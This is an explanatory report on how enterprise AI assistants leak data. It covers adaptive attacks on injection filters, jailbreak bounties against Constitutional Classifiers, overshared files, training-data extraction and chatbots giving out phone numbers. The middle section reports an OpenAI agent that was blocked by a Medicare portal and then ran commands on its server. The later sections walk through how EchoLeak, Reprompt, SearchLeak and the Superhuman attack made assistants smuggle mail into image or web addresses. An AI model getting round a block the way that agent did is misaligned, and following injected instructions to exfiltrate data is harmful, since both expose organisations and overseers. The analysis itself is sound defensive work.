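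The formula underestimates the success of an attacker who learns from each failure, because p rises over successive attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's replies and changes its approach between rounds. The attacker's success rate is 0% to 1% when only the first turn is counted, so a test that stopped there would miss any successes in later rounds.

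Rate limits slow an attacker down but don't change the odds of any single try. At ten tries a day, 100 tries take ten days. Account bans limit the number of tries per account. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the provider closes an account after ten failed tries, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding with one account and a 63% chance with ten. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

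Bans also affect innocent users. At the example firm, an employee who sends 20 prompts a day through a filter with a 1% false-positive rate sets off a false alarm about once every five working days. A rule that closed accounts after ten alarms would ban her in about ten weeks. Resetting the count each day would prevent this, but a patient attacker could stay under the daily limit.

Munirathinam's software has a gentler version, which filters a source more strictly after that source sends several texts that score just below the blocking threshold. In one test, ten such texts caused it to block a later text that it would otherwise have passed.

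None of this works well against indirect injection. The stranger who emails the purchasing manager has no account to ban, and he can easily get a new email address. If he sends the same message to all 2,000 employees, the filter will probably score every copy alike, so either all of them will pass or none will. If he practises on his own copy of the filter, the firm's rate limits don't affect him.

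### The best results for filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have held up much better than the injection filters. They guard against jailbreaks, and the main tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues recruited 183 people to test the prototype, who spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a domain. Nobody found one, despite rewards of up to $15,000. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests.

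A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals slightly and computing costs by 23.7%. However, participants in a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Cunningham and colleagues then paid people to attack four successive designs. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

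| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Answer checked together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

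Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest design, and its only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. The counts are so small that the difference between designs is less certain than it looks in the table. If the oldest and newest designs were equally strong and every attempt equally likely to work, a result at least this favourable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time.

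A bounty can also miss jailbreaks. None of the 569,000 attempts in the third design's bounty produced a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Newer filters need repairs too. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber filter.

Even so, one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is very different from a median of 46 queries, partly because the tasks differ. Instructions for a chemical weapon are dangerous wherever they appear, so a classifier can look for them in the answer however the attacker phrased the question, but whether forwarding an email is harmful depends on who asked for it. The jailbreaker also needs several detailed answers, each of which the classifier could block, while an injection may need only one action.

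Evading the classifiers often makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two evasion techniques on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and to 49% with the other. Such a drop removes much of the model's value to someone who wants expert help with a weapon, but it matters less to an attacker who wants an assistant to forward an email, which takes no expert knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two techniques because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

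### When a higher cost is enough

If each independent try costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. A filter deters an attacker who cares about money once c/p exceeds what a success is worth to him. A cheap filter may be enough against crude abuse, such as getting a shopping assistant to swear, because success is worth little and a few failures will put most people off. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

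Weapons are a harder case. Thirty hours of skilled work is a real obstacle, and the failed attempts give the provider time to notice and close the account. But a single success could do enormous harm, and whoever finds a jailbreak can pass it on to people who could not have found it themselves. Those people can skip the thirty hours of work until the provider learns of the jailbreak and retrains the classifier. Anthropic's results are a good reason to use such filters, but they don't measure how many determined people would give up.

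The measured increase in cost is far too small to deter theft of company data. PIGuard, the most resistant filter in the Gemini test, raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46. If a query cost ten cents, the cost of access to a mailbox would rise from $1.30 to $4.60. In the 29% of cases where the search failed, the attacker would have spent $80 before giving up. An attacker can also reuse a successful text against other firms with the same filter, and no firm can take back stolen data. The example firm should therefore assume that some injections will get through and rely on its other defences to limit the damage.

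Filters should be tested differently for accidental leaks, because the people who cause them are not adapting to the filter. The Samsung engineers who pasted source code into ChatGPT were not trying to beat a filter, and a warning might well have stopped them. A fixed test set drawn from the firm's own prompts is therefore a fair way to measure how many such leaks a filter would catch.

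## What can a model with broad data access reveal without being attacked?

Filters do little to help when an employee asks a question in good faith and the assistant answers it from a company file that nobody meant her to see. This usually happens because the file was shared too widely.

### Permissions nobody remembers giving

Copilot searches with the permissions of the person asking, so any mistake in those permissions carries over into its answers. Microsoft says Copilot can also use a file that an employee has open in an Office app, even if the file is on a USB stick rather than in the firm's stored mail and documents.

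File permissions become too broad through ordinary mistakes. Someone picks the "anyone in the company" sharing link to avoid typing forty names. An accountant moves to sales but stays in the finance group. A team opens a folder to everyone for one project and later uses it for something else. These mistakes used to do little harm because few people went looking for the files, and those who did had to know where a file was or guess the words in it. Keyword search could already find such files, so assistants didn't create the exposure.

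Search by meaning removes most of the guesswork. The software runs each passage through a model that turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. It does the same with the question and then compares the two, commonly with this formula:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's, and the bars denote length. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. A passage can score high without sharing any words with the question. The software ranks the passages that the employee is allowed to open and adds the top few to the prompt.

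Suppose that in 2021 a payroll analyst at the example firm meant to share the salary spreadsheet with three directors but shared it with all 2,000 employees. Its title is "Band review final v3" and its column headings use "base comp", so a keyword search for "salary" misses it. Five years later, the purchasing manager is preparing for her appraisal and asks the assistant what people at her level usually earn. The spreadsheet ranks near the top of the search results and passes the permission check, so the assistant gives her a range and names the colleagues at either end. She has broken no rule, and she may not realise that the source was confidential.

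If one prompt in 2,000 is about pay, the firm's employees ask 20 such questions a day. If the spreadsheet gets into a tenth of those prompts, two answers a day will draw on it, or 500 in a working year. These rates are invented, but ordinary curiosity is enough to produce them.

NHS England doesn't expect Copilot to use extensive patient data, since health organisations shouldn't deploy Microsoft 365 as a clinical system. It still tells these organisations to restrict personal data, including HR records, to the people who need it.

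The best-known figures on how common oversharing is come from companies that sell software for finding and fixing it. In its 2025 *State of Data Security Report*, Varonis examined 1,000 organisations and found that 99% had sensitive data exposed where AI tools could surface it. A measure of this kind easily reaches nearly 100%. If a firm has a million files, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being both sensitive and too widely shared, it will have about ten such files on average and a more than 99.99% chance of having at least one. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show whether a firm has ten such files or a hundred thousand.

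Concentric AI, another seller of data security software, reported that Copilot accessed nearly three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025. That figure measures use, much of which may have been proper, as when a payroll clerk asks about payroll. Neither headline figure measures how many of a firm's sensitive files are open to people with no need for them, or how often the assistant draws on those files, which a firm would want to know when deciding what to do.

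### Harmless facts that add up

An assistant can also reveal a secret that no single file contains. Suppose the purchasing manager asks whether anything might change packaging orders for the firm's northern plant next year. The assistant finds that the lease ends in March, that the facilities team has cancelled a new boiler, and that the plant's director meets the head of HR and an employment lawyer every Tuesday. Each item is open to the whole firm for a good reason. Together they suggest that the plant is about to close, which the board has kept secret. An inference like this may also be wrong, and the assistant would then start a false rumour.

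Permissions can't prevent this, because they apply to one item at a time. Among 1,000 harmless items there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far too many to review. Labels have the same limitation, and some don't cover the whole item. According to Microsoft, a label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date, time or recipients. In the plant example, the list of recipients is the most revealing part.

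Researchers knew about the problem long before language models. Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of Americans, although Philippe Golle put the share at 63% in 2006. Language models have reduced the labour involved. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as each person's location and income. GPT-4's first guess agreed with human labellers up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do it.

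Both results are about identifying individuals from public or demographic data. They make the plant example plausible, but give little evidence of how often an office assistant would piece together a company secret by chance.

### An answer with a wider audience than its source

When an assistant answers in a shared channel, everyone there sees the answer, not just the person who asked. Suppose the head of HR asks an assistant in a channel of 40 people how much of the bonus budget is left. Only she and three directors are allowed to open the bonus file. If the assistant checks only her permissions, it will post the figure to all 40 people.

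A safe answer requires every member of the channel to have access to every source. With C for the members of the channel and R₁ to Rₙ for the people who may read each of the n sources, the condition is:

C ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Microsoft states that Channel Agent, its assistant for channels in the Teams chat software, checks the permissions of the user who asks but not those of everyone in the channel, so it could summarise items that some members can't open. The software warns the person asking, and administrators can turn the agent off. The agent also doesn't support information barriers, the rules that some firms use to keep two departments from sharing information.

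Microsoft doesn't explain the choice on that page, but a strict test would make the agent much less useful. Suppose an answer draws on five sources and each of the 40 members has a 99% chance of being able to open each one. If those chances are independent, all 200 checks would pass only about 13% of the time. The agent would refuse most questions, often because one person who never reads the channel can't open one of the sources.

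### When a confidentiality label fails

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that an employee or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. A firm can then write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that restricts what software may do with labelled items. One such policy stops Copilot from using their content in its answers.

In early 2026 this rule failed for some email. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026) quotes a service notice (CW1226324, 3 February) in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't appear to be affected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February. Fox News dates the fault from 21 January, but Office365ITPros says customers first reported it that day, so it may have begun earlier.

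The reports that Copilot summarised confidential emails were therefore correct, but Microsoft told Fox News that the labelled emails Copilot Chat could draw on were written by the user, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The fault still defeated the purpose of the rule, which was to keep labelled text out of Copilot even when the person asking is allowed to read it. Office365ITPros also points out that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so testing that folder before release should have been easy.

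"Authorised" in Microsoft's statement means that the permissions allow it. The purchasing manager was authorised in the same sense to open the salary spreadsheet.

Labels also have gaps when they work as designed. Microsoft says that a label on a team or site doesn't pass to the items inside it, so Copilot can summarise messages from a team labelled Confidential without showing the label. Copilot also doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, or labels on outside data that it receives through plugins. Microsoft extended the blocking rule to email in 2025, but only for messages sent on or after 1 January that year, according to a notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025).

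Encryption gives finer control, because it can separate the right to view a document from the right to copy text out of it. If an employee can view a document but not copy from it, Copilot will usually give her a link and no summary. Microsoft lists exceptions, though, including some documents that were encrypted separately from the label.

### What the model remembers from training

The cases so far depend on documents that the software fetches when a user asks a question. A model can also reproduce text from its training data without searching. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the next token in each training text more likely. If a text is repeated often enough, or is distinctive enough, the model may learn to continue it word for word.

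Researchers use two tests of whether a model can reproduce its training data. Text is extractable if someone without access to that data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it. Text is discoverable if the model continues it correctly when given the words that came before it in the training data. Extractability better represents a real leak but is harder to measure.

The chance that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token. A model that gives every correct token a 99% probability will reproduce a 50-token passage 61% of the time. At 90% per token the chance drops to 0.5%, but 100 independent tries would still succeed at least once about 40% of the time. For this reason, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues argue that tests allowing a single attempt understate what a model has memorised (*Measuring memorization in language models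 via probabilistic extraction*, 2025).

The first major extraction study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers generated 600,000 samples, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Of these, 46 named private individuals and 32 contained contact details. Some of the personal details appeared in only one training document. Later work by many of the same researchers found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of times a text is repeated and the length of the prompt.

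Training ChatGPT to converse hid the text it had memorised but did not remove it, although many people had assumed that such training would make chatbots safer than models that simply continue text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that a repetitive request made ChatGPT drop its conversational manner and emit training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, and 16.9% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information. OpenAI has since blocked that method.

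More recent studies have focused on books, largely because of copyright disputes. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. Most models had not memorised most of the books tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial systems. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the same book nearly word for word, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% without a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%.

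Those models were a generation or more old by October 2026. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because the web is full of copies of it and quotations from it. The results show that large models still store long passages and that refusals can conceal this. They are weak evidence about whether a model has stored a telephone number that appears on one obscure page.

The example firm's own files are not at risk in this way unless someone trains a model on them. Retrieval can leave out a document that the purchasing manager is not allowed to open, but a model's parameters carry no permissions. If the firm trained a model on its mail, anyone who could use that model could, in principle, extract what it had memorised.

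### Private contact details

A chatbot that gives out someone's phone number may have memorised it, just found it on the web or made it up, and the reply can look the same in all three cases.

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on people whose phone numbers chatbots had given to strangers. One was a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. Her article also covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

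Guo's article prompted Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, to ask five chatbots for his own details. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, reports these results:

| Chatbot | Response to the request for his phone number | What else it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gave a real number that he had used for many years but no longer has | A former home address |
| Grok | Refused, even when told it was a matter of life and death | Nothing reported |
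| Claude | Refused, citing privacy | Nothing reported |
| Perplexity | Refused | His username on Signal, a messaging app |
| Gemini | Refused | Two email addresses that he publishes himself |

ChatGPT probably hadn't memorised its answer. Novak thinks the answer came from a PDF of a records request he sent to a US government agency in 2016, which also contained the address. The PDF was always public, but hardly anyone would have found it, which makes it the web equivalent of the salary spreadsheet. When he asked for a number in California, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

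The other four systems may have had the number even though they refused to give it in that conversation. Gemini's behaviour also depended on the direction of the question. When given a number that Novak hands out freely, it correctly named him as the owner, which none of the others would do. This was one man's informal test, and results might differ for a private person with a smaller online presence.

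A Spanish case shows how hard it can be to find out why a chatbot gave out a private phone number. An engineer identified only as Fernando received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach pharmacies, shops and other businesses. In most of the cases he could trace, the number had come from Gemini, and in one it had come from ChatGPT, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), which draws on a report in El País. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may once have appeared on commercial pages and entered the training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggests that the models may have invented it, and Google also pointed to this explanation.

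An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, which is some evidence that it didn't come from a live search. The repetition rules out purely random invention, since Spain has well over 100 million possible mobile numbers. It doesn't rule out Hernández-Orallo's explanation, because language models are more likely to produce some sequences of digits than others and could repeatedly produce the same one.

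The remedy depends on how the model produced the number. If the number came from a web page, the person it belongs to can ask the site to take the page down. If the model memorised the number, it stays in the model until the developer retrains the model, although an output filter can block it in the meantime. An invented number has no source to delete, so a filter is about all the developer can offer.

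### An agent that got around the permission check

In all these cases the software stayed within the access it had. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent exceeded its access, although no outsider had told it to. OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent was an internal system without the safeguards that public models usually have. After it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

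Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures. When the portal blocked the agent from certain information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI later told the government by email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back.

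Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Government staff had also found none by 18 September, but they were still going through the logs.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event |
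|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
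| 24 September | The government announces the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, including 29 after its staff had documented the incident. It found the breach only by looking back through records of billions of agent runs, which is an argument for keeping such records. The Australian side did not detect the breach on its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

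Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the start of his evidence to the inquiry. He said the company had waited to inform people because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned to inform them even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

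Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended. In September, ministers had described the agent's visits to three other Australian sites as normal use of public information. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public.

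Ministers called the harm minor, and the evidence so far supports that, but the method is more worrying than the data. Copilot's permission check runs in the search software, outside the model, so an assistant that can only call that search can do little to get around it. An agent that can run programs or send its own requests to a server can look for flaws in the check. If the purchasing manager's assistant had such tools, even correct permissions would protect the salary spreadsheet only as well as the server enforced them.

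In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including a new regulator and compulsory reporting of such incidents. The agent had broken no existing law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty.

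## How do outsiders use an assistant's access to take data?

An outsider doesn't need a password to take the example firm's mail if he can get the assistant to fetch it. The assistant already has access to the mail, and it may read whatever he emails to an employee. He still needs a way to receive the mail, because the assistant answers the purchasing manager, not him.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an assistant: it has access to private data, it reads text that the outsider controls, and it can send data out. He argues that an attacker can easily exploit any system that meets all three, and that the only safe course is to avoid combining them.

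### Why the conditions occur together

Customers want the features that create these conditions. The example firm bought its assistant to search mail, files and calendars. Much of that mail comes from suppliers, so the assistant can't help the purchasing manager without reading text that outsiders wrote.

An assistant can send data out without an email tool, because a web address can carry data. The part after the site's name can contain any text, and whoever runs the site can read that text in the server's log. If the assistant writes an address containing the firm's data in its answer, the data leaves the firm when the employee clicks on the link or the app opens it automatically to show an image.

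A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI assistants, which could read problem reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes. Separate tools can also meet the conditions together. A firm might connect its assistant to a private database, which is fairly safe alone, and add a web browsing tool a year later, and neither tool's vendor would control the combination.

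The three conditions concern only data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out can still do harm if an injected instruction makes it tell the purchasing manager that a fraudster's bank details are her supplier's.

### The confused deputy

Permission checks don't prevent this kind of theft, because the assistant acts as a confused deputy. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage records there, and the same folder held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's rights.

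The compiler had permissions from both its owner and its user, and had no way to track whose it was using. Hardy proposed attaching the permission to the request. A user who named a file would also hand over his own right to write to it, and the compiler would use only that right. A user who named the billing file would have no such right to hand over, so the compiler wouldn't write to it.

Under the same remedy, a stranger's email would carry only the stranger's rights, which don't include access to the purchasing manager's mailbox. This is hard to apply to a model because it receives the manager's question and the stranger's email in one stream of text, whereas the compiler received the file name as a separate item.

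### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send company data to the email's sender. They named the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

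"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email. The attack starts only when she asks Copilot a question that makes the search software retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many common office subjects, such as leave and staff induction. Search software usually compares the question with each passage separately, so a long email has many chances to match. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but their email came up for questions on various topics.

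Even a rare match would be enough. Suppose such an email matches one prompt in 1,000. The purchasing manager sends 20 prompts a day, so she has a 63% chance of retrieving it within ten weeks. If the attacker sends it to all 2,000 employees, they will retrieve it about 40 times on the first day.

The attack then had to get past several safeguards, each of which relied on an assumption that turned out to be false.

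| Stage | Assumption | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Hostile instructions look as if they are meant for an AI | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| The model | Text from outside the firm won't control what happens to text from inside | Copilot picked out the most sensitive information in its prompt and put it into a web address |
| Link removal | The filter recognises every way of writing an outside link | It removed links in the usual notation but missed a less common one |
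| Display of the answer | Data can leave only if the user clicks | The browser fetched an image automatically |
| List of approved sites | An approved site won't pass data to an unapproved one | A Microsoft Teams address fetched content from any server named in the request |
| Source references | The user can see which documents shaped the answer | The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out |

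The researchers' first version produced a link that the employee had to click, as in the Copilot flaw that Rehberger reported in 2024. They switched to an image, which needed no click, but the browser blocked it because its site was not in Microsoft's content security policy, the list of sites from which Copilot's page may load images. They searched the approved sites and found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, that worked only if the victim accepted an invitation. They then found the Teams address, which needed no invitation.

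A researcher who works through the layers in this way, testing each safeguard separately, needs to beat each one only once and can then combine the solutions in one email. This defeats the usual argument for having several layers, which is that if five independent safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 100,000 would get through all five. That figure applies to an attacker who keeps sending the same kind of email.

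EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's prompt at that moment. According to Ravia, this included the conversation, the mail, files and Teams messages retrieved for the question, and details such as the names of the user and her organisation. That is much less than the whole mailbox. The attacker could have received the draft contract and the supplier's emails if the purchasing manager had asked about her supplier's contract, or the plans for dismissals if the head of HR had asked about those. The attacker couldn't choose the question, but could reach many employees and wait for one of them to ask about something sensitive.

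Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to the record republished by GCVE (2025). Both agreed that the attack was easy, needed no account and no action by the victim, and exposed highly confidential data. Microsoft also judged that an attacker could alter some data, which adds 0.7 points, and that the harm spread beyond the faulty component, which adds 1.1. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement over whether Copilot and the data it reads belong to the same security zone.

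Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, and published it on 11 June. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they had no good way to protect themselves before the fix, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack.

There are no known victims. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Microsoft was in a better position to check than its customers, because both Copilot and the Teams address ran on its servers, while a customer's own monitoring would have shown only a browser loading a picture from Microsoft. But Ravia doesn't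 explain how Microsoft checked, and whether it could rule out earlier attacks would depend on how far back its logs went.

### Was EchoLeak new?

Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused actual data theft from a production system. They worked from published material and didn't reproduce the attack. "Real-world" in their paper's subtitle means that the attack worked on a product in use, since neither they nor its discoverers know of any criminal use.

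EchoLeak wasn't the first successful attack of this kind. Willison lists 14 earlier reports of data theft through assistants between April 2023 and February 2025, including ones against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile document or could take only very limited data, while EchoLeak had neither limitation.

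Ravia also argues that the attack should have its own category, "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to the stack overflow, a type of memory error. Once programmers had distinguished stack overflows from other memory errors, they could design a specific defence, a marker value that the computer checks before it continues. Willison (2025) replied that the pattern was not new and did not need a name, because prompt injection has always worked by exploiting the fact that models cannot take the source of their text into account.

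The marker value works for memory errors because the computer can check the exact place where damage would show. Detecting a scope violation is harder because it requires tracking which source prompted each action, and the model's single stream of text doesn't reliably preserve that. Ravia's category may still be useful to people who build software around the model, since that software can keep track of sources.

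### Attacks that start with a link

In EchoLeak, the outsider's text arrived by email, while in two later attacks on Copilot it arrived in a link. Many assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so an attacker can write a link that opens the assistant and asks it a question of the attacker's choosing.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes such an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, and one click was enough. Copilot's check against leaking personal details in web requests covered only the first request. In Varonis' test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request and sent it in the second. The attacker's server could reply with further instructions based on what it had received, so inspecting the original link wouldn't show what the attacker had taken. The attack continued even after the user closed the chat.

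The researchers took the test user's name, location and details of events from the chat history, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). BeyondMachines reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw on 31 August 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it 135 days later, on 13 January 2026. Varonis mentions no victims.

Reprompt also shows that an attacker's text can look like the user's own. The attacker's first message arrived where the user's question normally goes, so a system that marks emails and web pages as untrusted would probably have left it unmarked.

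In January, Varonis wrote that Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. By June, Varonis had made the same kind of link work in Copilot's search tool for businesses, as described in its *SearchLeak* (2026). The link made Copilot search the victim's mail and put what it found into an image address. A Microsoft safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran.

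Microsoft had stopped EchoLeak, but the browser still had its list of approved sites, and another site on it could forward data in much the same way. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the list, and its image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. Data could therefore travel from the browser to Bing and then to the attacker. Bing had also been on the list that Ravia published a year earlier.

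SearchLeak could reach more data than EchoLeak because the attacker wrote the search himself. According to Varonis, it could reach emails, one-time security codes, meeting details and any indexed file that the victim has permission to open. At the example firm, that would include the overshared salary spreadsheet, so a click by any of the 2,000 employees could expose it.

SearchLeak scored lower than EchoLeak. Microsoft called it critical but gave it 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the difference to the click, which Microsoft counted as an obstacle and the database did not. In Varonis' own account, the attack requires the click, so Microsoft's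 reading fits it better. The scoring system is also a poor guide to how much data is at risk, because it has only three grades for lost confidentiality and the top grade can cover both a single conversation and a whole mailbox.

Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes it as a research demonstration and says there are no reports of anyone exploiting it. Varonis does not say whether anyone has.

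### The Superhuman mail assistant

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on the mail app Superhuman in which the victim did nothing unusual. A test user asked the app's assistant to summarise the past hour's mail, which included an unopened message containing a prompt injection. The assistant put the contents of other emails into an image address, and the browser sent them to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

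Superhuman's list of approved sites included Google Docs. Google Forms, the survey service, runs on the same domain and can accept responses submitted through a web address. An attacker who owned a form could therefore read the emails as survey responses. In one answer, PromptArmor's researchers extracted parts of more than 40 emails. In another test, they extracted the full text of several sensitive emails containing financial, legal and medical information.

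The assistant could also open web pages to answer questions, and the researchers found that an injection could make it open the attacker's site with text from emails in the URL. This route didn't depend on images or on the list of approved sites, so blocking Google Forms would not have stopped it.

The researchers found a similar image fault in two related products, and the comparison supports Willison's account. Superhuman Go, an assistant that reads web pages and connects to services such as Gmail, was seriously exposed. In one test, a hostile passage on a review site caused it to leak financial figures from an email. Grammarly's document assistant had the fault too, but it appeared to read only the open document and the user's questions. It was therefore unlikely to process private data and hostile text together, and PromptArmor considered the risk low.

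Superhuman responded quickly after PromptArmor reported the first findings on Friday 5 December 2025. It switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and issued a first fix on Tuesday. By 11 January 2026, the day before publication, it had also fixed the vulnerabilities reported later. PromptArmor mentions no victims.

The table below shows how each of the four cases met the three conditions.

| Case | Private data in reach | How the outsider's text got in | How data got out |
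|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Everything in Copilot's prompt | An email | An image loaded through Teams |
| Reprompt | Personal details and chat history | A link, then replies from the attacker's server | Web requests by Copilot |
| SearchLeak | Mail, calendar and files the victim may open | A link | An image loaded through Bing |
| Superhuman | Recent emails | An unopened email | An image address that submitted a Google form, or a web request by the assistant |

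### Repaired faults and the condition that remains

Vendors can permanently fix most of the individual faults. Microsoft can make a filter recognize a second notation for links, check every web request instead of only the first, and sanitize an answer before the browser displays it. Willison found that vendors fixed almost all the cases he had listed by June 2025, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

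They choose that condition because it is usually the easiest to remove. A mail assistant must read private mail to be useful, and it must read mail from outsiders to tell the purchasing manager what her supplier wants. But most people would hardly notice if it stopped loading images from other sites.

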